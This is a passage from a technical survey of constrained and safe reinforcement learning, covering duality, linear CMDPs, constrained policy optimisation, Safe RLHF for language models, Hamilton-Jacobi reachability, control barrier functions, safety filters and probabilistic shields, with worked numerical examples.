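Even without the noise condition, an optimal policy may need little randomness. González Hernández and Villarreal (2009) show in *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes* that with $m$ limits on average cost per step, some optimal policy mixes at most $m+1$ deterministic ones. The one-state robot has one limit and mixes two policies, "always fast" and "always slow".

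Strong duality can fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the cost limit must hold for the worst of them. Different policies may have different worst cases, so the argument based on averaging occupancy measures no longer applies. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example with a positive duality gap, which disappears when the transition probabilities are known exactly.

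### What a neural network can represent

A computer cannot store an arbitrary function of a continuous state, so it stores the parameters of a formula. Paternain and colleagues call a family of policies $\epsilon$-universal if, for every possible policy, the family contains one whose action probabilities in each state differ from that policy's by at most $\epsilon$ in total. These differences can compound because a slightly different action leads to a slightly different state, but the resulting distributions over states and actions differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

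To bound the loss in return, one can tighten the cost limit a little, find the best policy for the tighter limit, and approximate that policy within the family. The tightening leaves room for errors in the cost. If $B_r$ and $B_c$ are the largest reward and cost in a single step and $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the tighter limit, the loss is at most

$$(B_r+\lambda B_c)\,\frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

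With $B_r=B_c=1$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=0.4$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, this is 0.14, compared with a best return of 6.8. The limit has to be 0.1 tighter, so with a budget of 0.05, no policy would meet the tighter limit and the bound would be useless.

The published theorem has $1-\gamma$ where the formula above has $(1-\gamma)^2$, and the published version appears to be a slip. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls off a ledge, and its network cannot reduce the probability of falling below 0.0005 per step. The family is $\epsilon$-universal for $\epsilon=0.001$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that never falls earns 100, while the network earns at most about 95.3. The loss of about 4.7 exceeds the 0.1 that the published bound allows, but is within the 10 allowed by the squared version.

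Large networks can approximate any continuous function, so $\epsilon$ can in principle be made arbitrarily small. In practice, as Paternain and colleagues acknowledge, most networks output only the mean and sometimes the variance of a distribution over actions. For example, a robot heading straight for a pillar should swerve left or right, but a bell curve centred on "straight ahead" puts most of its weight on the worst action. The curve could be centred on one side instead, but it cannot represent a policy that mixes the two, and a cost limit may make that mixture optimal.

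They tested coarse policy families on a grid with a short, unsafe bridge and a long, safe one. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they forced neighbouring cells to share a policy, the duality gap grew with the size of the shared blocks, and with the largest blocks the agent never learned to reach the goal.

Paternain and colleagues also prove convergence for a simple algorithm that alternates between solving the penalised learning problem for the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier. They assume that the learner always comes within some $\delta$ of the best solution, but training a neural network may end at a much worse one. The theorem also bounds the value of the dual problem, not the cost of the final policy. That cost can be far over the limit even at the right multiplier, as with the one-state robot.

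### Learning when the features are known

To learn from data in a space too large for counters, the agent has to generalise from states it has visited to states it has not. A linear CMDP makes this possible by assumption. Every state and action has a known list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(s,a)$, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_i(s').$$

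The functions $\mu_i$ are unknown but the same for every state. The expected value of the next state is therefore a weighted sum of the $d$ features, whatever values the agent assigns to future states. The agent can estimate these $d$ weights by regression instead of estimating one number per state.

For example, a robot at position $x$ in a corridor of length 1 might have the features $1-x$ and $x$ for the action "wait". If it has waited 100 times at each end and never in the middle, a table has no data about the middle. The uncertainty in a linear CMDP is proportional to $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi}$, where $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over past visits. This expression is about 0.10 at either end and 0.07 in the middle. The uncertainty is lower in the middle, even though the robot has never waited there, because the features there are the average of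 the features at the two ends, where it has data. If every state and action had its own feature, the same formula would give $1/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ visits, which is the count-based uncertainty from the finite theory.

This confidence is justified only if the linear assumption holds. With these two features, a robot waiting in the middle of the corridor would have to end up where robots from the left end go half the time and where robots from the right end go the other half, but a real robot would stay roughly where it is. Describing precise movement takes about as many features as there are distinguishable places, so the linear model simplifies the problem least when motion is most predictable. If there is a hole in the floor halfway along the corridor, the agent's error bars will not reflect the danger.

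Tran and colleagues use this structure to extend last-iterate guarantees to online learning in large state spaces. Their algorithm has two components, a critic and an actor, which the main proof treats as oracles (subroutines that only have to satisfy stated conditions). The critic estimates how good each action is and how much cost the policy incurs. Its estimates must be optimistic, so that the agent tries uncertain actions, and the estimated totals must be close to the true ones. The actor stores the policy.

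Under the exponential policy update used by the finite algorithms, the exact policy after a thousand updates depends on a thousand critics. Tran and colleagues compress the policy into a fixed number of parameters after every update by fitting the differences in value between actions. Differences are enough because adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state leaves the action probabilities unchanged. Since checking every state would be impossible, they fit these differences on a small selected set of states and pairs of actions, which they take as given.

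The multiplier update is the regularised one from the finite theory. If $\Phi_k$ measures the distance of the current policy and multiplier from the regularised solution, then, leaving out constants,

$$\Phi_{k+1}\le(1-\eta\tau)\,\Phi_k+\eta\,(\text{critic error}+H\,\epsilon_{\text{act}})+\eta^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\tau$ the strength of regularisation, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $\epsilon_{\text{act}}$ the error from compressing the policy. Each update reduces the distance by a fraction $\eta\tau$, but the compression error adds up to $\eta H\epsilon_{\text{act}}$, which alone can keep the distance near $H\epsilon_{\text{act}}/\tau$. A smaller $\tau$ brings the regularised problem closer to the original but increases the effect of this error.

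The final error in reward and cost includes a term of order $H^{5/3}\epsilon_{\text{act}}^{1/3}$, so the actor's error $\epsilon_{\text{act}}$ must be much smaller than the target error because of the cube root. For episodes of ten steps, a generous Slater gap of 1 and a target error of 0.1, the actor's error can be at most about $10^{-8}$.

### Why the exponent fell from 14 to 6

Most of the improvement in the finite case, from order $\varepsilon^{-14}$ to order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes, comes from the cap on the multiplier. As in the one-state example, regularisation leaves an excess cost of $\tau$ times the multiplier. This relation fails if the multiplier reaches its cap, because the penalty can no longer rise to reduce the violation.

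Müller and colleagues could not rule out that the regularised multiplier reaches a fixed cap, so their analysis lets the cap grow like $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error, and makes the regularisation strength $\tau$ as small as $\varepsilon^2$. Tran and colleagues use the Slater condition to prove that the multiplier always stays below a fixed cap. The excess cost is then proportional to $\tau$, so $\tau$ can be of order $\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.01, $\tau$ is roughly 0.01 instead of 0.0001, and the algorithm converges much faster.

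The $\varepsilon^{-6}$ rate applies when the agent keeps all its old data. If it collects a new batch for every policy, the rate is $\varepsilon^{-10}$, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as many episodes instead of 64 times. The best known lower bound is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, so there may be room for improvement. The comparison with Müller and colleagues is slightly uneven because their theorem also limits violations during training, while the new one covers only the returned policy.

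For linear CMDPs, the bound grows roughly with the cube of the number of features and only logarithmically with the number of actions, and it does not depend on the number of states. Tran and colleagues prove a similar result for more general families of functions. They assume the family contains the reward plus the expected next value for every possible value function, which is again a strong condition.

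Formally, though, Tran and colleagues assume a finite state space. Their result would cover the robot arm with $10^{12}$ binned states if suitable features were found, but not a continuous arm. This restriction looks fairly minor because the bound does not grow with the number of states. The restriction to finitely many actions is more serious, because both the actor's normalisation and the entropy term depend on it. They leave continuous actions and neural networks to future work.

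The bound is also too large to be a useful estimate of training time. With an exact actor, it contains $H^{16}/\varepsilon^{6}$, which is $10^{22}$ for ten steps and an error of 0.1. In the experiment, which used a small synthetic linear CMDP, 15,000 updates were enough to show that regularisation reduced the oscillations.

The guarantee holds only once training ends, so a physical robot needs other protection during training. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a cautious policy obtained from old data or a simulator. Their agent explores using a learned model of the dynamics and switches to the cautious policy if exploring looks unsafe under a pessimistic prediction. They prove that the agent is safe throughout learning and converges to an optimal policy, provided that the cautious policy is safe and the model's uncertainty estimates are not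 too low.

### Continuous actions

Rozada and colleagues allow continuous states and actions. Their regularisation penalises large actions instead of rewarding randomness, so the policy can remain deterministic. With exact values, the last policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ updates. If the algorithm has to estimate the values from simulated runs, it needs about $\varepsilon^{-18}$ runs, so halving the error takes about 262,000 times as many.

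The central assumption is that the value of an action is concave in the action, so that it has a single peak. This holds for a system with linear dynamics and quadratic penalties, but not for a robot facing a pillar, where swerving left and swerving right are both good and everything in between is bad. A stronger penalty on large actions can restore concavity, but the error then no longer goes to zero.

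In the experiments, the method steered a simulated vehicle to a target under a velocity limit and slowed a simulated fluid under a limit on total control effort. Its oscillations died out in both tasks, while those of a standard dual method continued. The fluid has non-linear dynamics, so the method also worked outside the linear case, where concavity is easy to justify.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead trains a stochastic policy and removes the randomness at deployment, with last-iterate guarantees for general policy parameterizations. Tran and colleagues note that earlier results for general parameterizations assume that following the gradient leads to a global optimum and do not address exploration. Both problems are central when a network learns from its own experience.

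### Deep reinforcement learning

Most practical systems use neural networks and satisfy none of these conditions. The best-known method is constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) describes each CPO update as maximising an approximation of the reward subject to a linear approximation of the cost limit, with a trust region restricting how far the policy may move. According to *Constrained Policy Optimization* in the documentation of the OmniSafe software library, CPO guarantees that each iteration nearly satisfies the constraint.

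The constraint is only nearly satisfied because a linear approximation of the cost is accurate only for small policy changes. The implementation also estimates the reward and cost from samples of the current policy, and an unrepresentative sample can make an unsafe update look safe. C-TRPO, the method in *Embedding Safety into RL*, reshapes the trust region so that it contains only policies that meet the cost limit. This gives a stronger guarantee, that the constraint holds throughout training, but an implementation still has to estimate the boundary of that region.

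Budgeted reinforcement learning makes the cost limit an input to the policy, so an operator can change the limit after training. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach from known finite models to continuous states. At each step, the policy chooses an action and the budget for the remaining steps. If no single action uses the budget exactly, the policy mixes a lower-cost action with a higher-cost one.

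Carrara and colleagues prove that the optimal values are a fixed point of a budgeted update rule similar to value iteration. Ordinary value iteration converges because each update brings any two estimates closer together. But they show that the budgeted update can push two estimates apart by an arbitrarily large factor whenever there are at least two actions. Repeating it may therefore fail to converge or converge to the wrong fixed point.

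Convergence does follow if extra cost brings little extra reward. With $\gamma=0.9$, the rewards of two actions may differ by at most about 0.11 times the difference in their costs. The ratio for the one-state robot is 0.4, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Two actions with equal cost would also need equal reward, which rules out most real tasks. The neural version worked in a simulated dialogue system and in simulated driving, and the authors observed convergence in their experiments, though no theorem explains it.

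More recent methods first find a better policy and then train a neural network to imitate it. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) begins by computing an ideal distribution over actions that meets the limit. In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) improve the policy gradually instead of going directly to a safe distribution. Their first step finds a policy without restricting its form, and they prove that this policy moves closer to the set of policies that meet the limits. They also prove that this general class of incremental methods converges to the safe set.

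Such convergence concerns the limits and does not ensure the highest possible reward. The contraction guarantee applies to the first step, not to how well the network copies the result. If the solution for the one-state robot is to drive fast 20% of the time and the network learns 23%, the cost is 2.3 instead of 2. The next round may correct this, but only if the copying errors are smaller than the improvements. In experiments, even the simplest version matched or outperformed carefully tuned alternatives, and training was more stable in its early stages.

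### Training language models

Constrained training of language models has the same mathematical form. Safe RLHF, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses two learned scores: $r(x,y)$ measures how helpful an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is, and $c(x,y)$ measures how harmful it is. Training maximises expected helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model $\pi_0$. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. The number of texts of a given length is finite but far too large to list in a table.

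The penalty makes the theory easier, because for each multiplier $\lambda$ there is exactly one best policy:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a harmful answer with scores $r=1$ and $c=1$ or a harmless one with $r=0.6$ and $c=0$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a harm limit of 0.2, the multiplier is about 0.54 and the model gives the harmful answer exactly 20% of the time. The oscillation between extreme policies has no counterpart here, provided the policy can follow the formula.

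*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proves strong duality for this problem under a regularity condition, and finds the multiplier by minimising a function of one variable. It applies the result when the model generates answers, so the model doesn't need retraining. The proof assumes that both scores are fixed and bounded, so its guarantee covers harm only as measured by the cost model.

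When developers do train the model, standard primal-dual updates may again converge only on average. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adds optimistic steps, like those in ReLOAD, to both the policy and multiplier updates. It proves that the last policy converges to an optimal one if the algorithm can adjust the distribution over answers directly. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts and answers, so training can only approximate such an update.

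*SafeDPO* (Kim et al., 2026) relies more on experiments. It builds safety into training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The paper reports large safety improvements with competitive helpfulness, and the method scaled to models with 13 billion parameters. Its theory concerns the optimum of the training objective, which a finite training run may not reach.

Even a perfectly trained model would satisfy the limit only on average. Peng, Guo and colleagues call the resulting problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If a model refuses four harmless questions (harm score 0) and gives a dangerous answer to another question (harm score 1), its average harm is 0.2, which meets any limit of 0.2 or higher.

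## Safety at every step through value functions and barrier functions

A limit that applies at every step rules out this kind of compensation, but it requires the agent to look ahead. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. It needs $10^2/(2\cdot 5)=10$ m to stop. At 8 m from the wall, it has not crashed yet, but it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even with full braking.

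The safe set of this car contains every combination of distance $d$ and speed $v$ with $d\ge v^2/10$. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and makes a decision only every 0.1 s, it must also allow for the metre it covers between decisions. At 10.5 m it can still stop if it brakes now, but if it keeps its speed, it will be at 9.5 m when it next decides, which is too close to stop. It can therefore safely keep its speed only if it is at least 11 m away.

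One short formula exactly describes a continuous safe set for the car. A walking robot has no such formula, so its safe set has to be computed or learned.

### The safety value

Let $g(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative in unsafe states, such as the distance to the wall, counted as negative beyond it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, assigns each state the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it keeps that minimum as large as possible:

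$$V(s)=\max_\pi\min_{t\ge 0} g(s_t).$$

For the car, $V=d-v^2/10$. At 10 m/s, $V$ is 2 when $d$ is 12 m and −2 when $d$ is 8 m. The safe set consists of the states where $V\ge 0$. In the robust version, an imaginary adversary chooses disturbances to make the value as low as possible. If ice can reduce the braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop.

The safety value depends only on the worst moment of a run, so its Bellman equation has a minimum where the usual one has a sum:

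$$V(s)=\min\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\}.$$

This equation has many solutions, so a learner can settle on the wrong one. If a car stands 5 m from the wall with its engine off, its next state is the same as its current one, and the equation becomes $V=\min\{5,V\}$. Every number up to 5 solves it. A learner that starts with an estimate of −3 will keep it forever and treat the parked car as unable to avoid a crash.

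Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\min\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\}.$$

Now only $V=5$ solves the equation for the parked car. With $\gamma=0.9$, one update changes the guess of −3 to $0.5-2.7=-2.2$, so the error falls from 8 to 7.2. In general, each update shrinks the largest error, because taking a minimum with $g$ or a maximum over actions never increases the largest gap between two estimates, and multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces it.

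*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next, needs this contraction for its convergence guarantee. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) states the contraction for all bounded functions of a continuous state and action, so it does not require a finite number of states.

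With discounting, a positive value no longer guarantees safety. Suppose the car's brakes have failed, it moves 1 m closer to the wall at each step, and its margin stays at −1 after the crash. No distance is safe, but the discounted value is positive from 4 m away with $\gamma=0.9$ and from 13 m away with $\gamma=0.99$. This happens because the present margin contributes to the value at every step and outweighs a crash that is far enough in the future.

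As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the true one, but the contraction weakens. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) controls accuracy and contraction separately. Its update follows the agent for a random number of steps and takes the worst margin along the way. It includes the learned value of the last state only with some probability. This probability provides the contraction, while longer stretches make the value more accurate. On simulated and real humanoid robots, the method located the boundary of the safe set better than one-step updates. However, it measures the safety of a given policy, not of the best possible one.

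El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount each future margin directly, which cannot change its sign, and prove that the update is still a contraction. With $\gamma=0.99$, the car with failed brakes now has a value of about −0.87 at 13 m. However, over an infinite horizon every permanently safe state has a value of zero, because discounting shrinks later positive margins toward zero. The value no longer shows how much room the agent has, and a small error in a neural network could make a safe state look unsafe or an unsafe one look safe.

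### Barrier functions

With a known safe set, an agent can check each action before taking it. A control barrier function $h$ is positive inside a safe region and zero on its boundary. For a system whose state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x)+B(x)u$ under the action $u$, *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard condition. In every state, some available action must satisfy

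$$\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+B(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha\,h(x).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The margin $h$ may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it, so it can approach zero without crossing it. If the task policy proposes $u_{\text{nom}}$, a filter solves

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to the condition above}$$

and executes the result. This is a small quadratic programme, because the condition is linear in $u$, and the filter solves it again at every control step.

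For the car, let $h=d-v^2/10$ and let $u$ be the braking in m/s². The condition becomes $u\ge5(1-\alpha h/v)$. At 10 m/s and 12 m from the wall, $h$ is 2. With $\alpha=1$, the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more, so the filter raises a proposed 1 m/s² to 4. With $\alpha=5$, it does not have to brake yet. On the boundary, where $h=0$, both settings require the full 5 m/s². *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same choice, in discrete time, between a filter that intervenes early and one that lets the agent go right up to the boundary.

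The safety proof follows $h$ along a path and needs neither a finite state space nor any learning. But the filter has to know the dynamics and the current state, and if the state is hidden, $h$ has to be a function of the belief. The filter also needs a suitable $h$, and the distance to the wall is not enough. Braking changes the speed first and the distance only later, so a car 1 m from the wall at 10 m/s still has a positive distance even though no action can prevent a crash. The function that works is $d-v^2/10$, which is the Hamilton-Jacobi value. According to *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023), there is no systematic way to find a barrier function for general nonlinear systems, and the known ones often cover only part of the safe set.

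The quadratic programme may also have no solution, for example when the condition on the boundary requires braking at 5 m/s² but worn brakes manage only 4. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for where a solution exists, but only for linear systems. Disturbances weaken the guarantee more gradually. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the system stays in a set somewhat larger than the original. A filter can also interfere with the task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies how filtered systems can come to rest in the wrong place or circle forever, even though the original controller would have reached its target.

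### Training a policy behind a perfect filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, a 2026 conference paper by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, proves that a perfect filter does not reduce the learner's performance in the limit, although many researchers have assumed that a filter also makes learning worse. The filter stays on during training, and the learner treats it as part of the environment.

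If the car is at 10.5 m and its policy proposes to accelerate, the filter makes it brake instead, and the learner records the reward for braking. Proposing to accelerate in that state therefore has the same effect as proposing to brake. Because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, the best proposal has the same value as the best safe action. The filtered problem and the problem restricted to safe actions therefore have the same Bellman equation, and since its update is a contraction, they have the same solution. The proof, in the extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), also holds for continuous states and actions.

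An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary MDPs also converges behind the filter, if it still meets conditions such as trying every relevant action often enough. Algorithms that use neural networks in continuous spaces usually have no such proof, even without the filter.

A perfect filter must replace every action that has any chance of taking the agent out of the largest safe set and leave all other actions alone. This requires exact knowledge of that set. A filter that makes the car brake at 15 m instead of 11 m is still safe, but the car may lose reward because it cannot use the space in between. A filter 10 cm too permissive can cause a crash. Random disturbances also need a firm bound. If gusts of wind follow a bell curve, a gust of any size is possible, so a small drone near a wall is never certain to be safe.

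Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car with 40 or 72 observed quantities, far beyond the roughly six dimensions that exact computation can handle. The filter that used a learned safety value allowed some violations, but fewer than constrained policy optimisation or an unfiltered learner. The researchers set its threshold by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest return and fewest violations, a procedure that would be unsafe on a physical robot.

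The other filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could come to a stop. It had no violations in either task across five training runs, and the policies earned at least as much reward as the alternatives. These results depended on an accurate simulator and on the fact that a stationary car is safe, which is not true of a drone in the air. They also exclude any violations while training the fallback policy, which took two million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the tasks.

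### Learning safety and the task together

Without a filter, the agent must learn what is safe while it learns the task. In 2023, Ganai and colleagues proposed learning the probability $\phi(s)$ that the agent will ever reach an unsafe state. This probability is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it equals the average of $\phi$ over the next states. Where the safest policy has $\phi=0$, the agent maximises reward subject to no violations. Where a violation is certain, it minimises the discounted total of violations. In between, the algorithm weights the two aims by the probability.

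The algorithm updates its estimates of reward and cost fastest, then the policy, then $\phi$, and the Lagrange multiplier slowest. For finite MDPs, Ganai and colleagues prove that it converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy, which small changes cannot improve but a very different policy might outperform. When they sped up or slowed down the learning of $\phi$ in their experiments, the agent became overcautious and collected less reward.

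Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove convergence to the highest return that any safe policy can achieve, again for finite spaces. They combine safety and reward in one value and do not need a multiplier. Leaving out disturbances, which they model as an adversary, the joint value of an action is

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r,g\}+\gamma\min\Big\{r+\mathbb E\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],\ Q^{\text{safe}}_\pi(s,a)\Big\}.$$

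$Q^{\text{safe}}_\pi$ is the discounted safety value of taking action $a$ and then following the current policy, and it caps the joint value. Suppose the expected return is 6. If the safety value is 50 and the current margin also exceeds the reward, the cap has no effect and the equation reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation, $Q=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E[\max Q]$. If the safety value is −2, the joint value is about −2, and the agent prefers any safe action.

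The cap can also penalise safe actions. A safe action with a margin of 0.5 would have a joint value of only about 0.5, although its return is 6. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply all margins by a constant $K$. Their theorem requires

$$K\ge K^*=\frac1\delta\Big(R_{\max}+\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\delta$ is the lowest safety value that any safe policy has anywhere in the safe set. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is $101/\delta$.

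The joint value determines the policy, the policy determines the safety value, and the safety value caps the joint value. Each update is a contraction if the other value stays fixed. But when two actions are almost tied, a tiny change in the joint value can switch the policy and make the safety value jump, so the contraction argument does not cover the combined update.

Rao and colleagues solve this by learning the safety value faster than the joint value, with the ratio of the joint value's step size to the safety value's going to zero. For example, with step sizes of $1/n^{0.6}$ for the safety value and $1/n$ for the joint value, the joint value's step size is 100 times smaller than the safety value's after 100,000 updates. The policy is therefore almost constant while the safety value adjusts to it. At exact ties the policy may keep switching, so the proof uses a set of possible learning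 directions instead of a single one.

The theorem concerns the set of joint values that are non-negative for safe actions and clearly negative for unsafe ones. Once the joint value is close enough to this set, its distance from the set shrinks exponentially, and from there it converges to the optimal safe return. The theorem assumes that learning gets this close and does not prove that it will from an arbitrary starting point. It also covers only the resulting policy, so the agent may still crash while exploring.

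Another assumption is that unsafe actions have clearly negative safety values. The car with failed brakes shows how discounting can violate this assumption when the crash is far away. Averaging over random outcomes can also violate it. If an action leads to a safety value of 1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, the average is 0.98, even though the action is not certain to be safe. Ganai and colleagues' probability $\phi$ would be at least 0.01 for this action.

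The constant $K$ prevents the result from simply extending to continuous spaces. A car parked right against the wall is still in the safe set, but its margin is zero, so $\delta=0$ and no finite $K$ is large enough. Another theorem covers some cases with $\delta=0$ by letting $K$ grow, but it requires a policy with a positive safety value in every safe state, and no policy has one for the parked car. On a grid, the safe cell nearest the boundary can be a small distance from it, but each halving of that distance doubles $K^*$.

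Rao and colleagues computed exact solutions for an object that slides along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, although the reward is highest at 1.2 units. The grid had 60,379 states, and the safe position closest to the limit was 0.01 units from it. With $\gamma=0.99$, $K^*$ would be at least 10,100.

| Method | Average return lost | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that switches to the safest action | 0.45 | 0.82 |
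| Filter that picks the nearest safe action | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Joint value, $K=20{,}000$ | 0 | 0 |
| Joint value, $K=10{,}000$ | 0.54 | 3.04 |
| Joint value, $K=1{,}000$ | 5.61 | 11.20 |

None of the methods violated the limit. The joint value was optimal with a large enough $K$, but with half that $K$ it did worse than either filter. The filters' losses do not contradict Oh and colleagues' theorem, because the task values here came from training without a filter.

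For continuous tasks, Rao and colleagues' JointSAC replaces the tables with neural networks. They tested it on eleven simulated tasks, such as hopping and walking, while an adversary pushed the robot. Over 1,500 test runs per task, the average number of unsafe time steps per run was 0.00 on seven tasks and at most 0.03 on the other four, so no more than about 3% of runs on any task contained a violation. Even zero violations in 1,500 independent runs would only rule out failure rates above about 0.2%, at 95% confidence.

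A safety filter also averaged 0.00 on seven tasks but reached 0.35 on one of the walking tasks. JointSAC earned more reward than the filter on ten of the eleven tasks, for example 3,267 against 1,170 on the standard hopping task. Methods with a Lagrange multiplier were less reliable, and one averaged 153 unsafe steps per run on a running task. The comparison with the filter again does not test the recipe by Oh and colleagues, because Rao and colleagues describe the policy behind the filter as unaware of safety.

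The neural version departs from the theorem in several ways. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that approximation errors break the strict guarantee that the agent stays in the safe set. They chose $K$ by experiment, between 200 and 1,200, because large values can make training unstable, as happened on one walking task. The safety network learned only twice as fast as the joint one, whereas the proof requires this ratio to grow without limit. Rao and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the full state and someone has specified a continuous safety margin. In fog, a car could not measure $d$, so it could not compute even the simple formula $d-v^2/10$.

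## Shields and verified policies in continuous spaces

The car's safe set followed from a formula for its braking distance. In a finite model, a computer can instead find the safe set by elimination. Suppose the car's distance from the wall is a whole number of cells. At each step, the car can change its speed by at most one cell per step, then moves at the new speed. The computer starts with every state in which the car has not crashed. In each round, it deletes the states where every action leads to a crash or to a deleted state.

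A car one cell from the wall at speed 3 moves at least two cells even if it brakes, so the first round deletes this state. A car two cells away at speed 3 can avoid a crash for one step by braking to speed 2, but it is then right at the wall at speed 2. The first round deleted that state, so the second round deletes the state that led to it. A car three cells away at speed 3 can stop in time. When a round deletes nothing, the remaining states form the safe set. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the car in the safe set, so it allows only braking when the car is three cells away at speed 3.

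If actions have random outcomes, the calculation uses the worst possible outcome, as if an opponent had chosen it. This is why computer scientists call it a safety game. With finitely many states, the calculation must end, because every round except the last deletes at least one state. In a continuous space, it may never end.

### A budget for risk

On a slippery floor every action may carry a small risk, and a safety game then leaves no allowed action. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. They first compute the lowest achievable risk $\beta(s)$, which is 1 in unsafe states and elsewhere satisfies

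$$\beta(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\beta(s').$$

Value iteration starting from zero approaches $\beta$ from below, so stopping it early would underestimate the danger. The method therefore uses interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound.

A shield that allows every action whose risk is below some threshold can still let small risks add up. A robot that takes a 1% risk a hundred times has a 63% chance of an accident. The 2025 shield therefore adds a risk budget to the state. Along with each action, the agent chooses a new budget for every state that might come next. The average of these budgets may not exceed the current one, and none may be lower than the $\beta$ of its state.

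For example, a robot with a risk budget of 5% considers a route that leads to a dry corridor with probability 0.9 and to an icy bridge with probability 0.1. The lowest achievable risk is 0 in the corridor and 20% on the bridge, so the route needs a budget of at least 2%. The robot can assign the remaining 3% to the corridor, giving it a budget of 3.3% there, or to the bridge, raising its budget there to 50%. With a budget of only 1%, it could take the route at most half the time, and only if it also had a risk-free alternative.

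The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed the initial budget, because the expected budget never increases and an unsafe state requires a budget of 1. This bound holds even for an untrained policy. If $\beta$ is exact, the best shielded policy is also the best of all policies that satisfy the limit.

The budget is a real number, so the shielded problem has a continuous state space even if the original was finite, and convergence proofs for tabular methods no longer apply. The researchers trained their agents with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The shielded agent respected the limit throughout training in all six test environments, the largest of which was a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 states relevant to safety. Constrained policy optimisation and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier also seemed to learn the limits, but neither earned a high reward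 in every environment.

The guarantee assumes known safety dynamics, meaning the parts of the transition probabilities that affect safety. In Pac-Man, these describe how the player and the ghost move but leave out the coins.

### Shields from data

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the known probabilities with intervals estimated from samples. Its shield is designed for the worst probabilities within those intervals. The safety guarantee holds for the real environment if every interval contains the true value, which has a probability of at least 95% in the experiments. In tests, the robust shields stayed within their safety limits, while shields that treated the estimates as exact often failed to do so with small or moderate samples. But with very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield existed.

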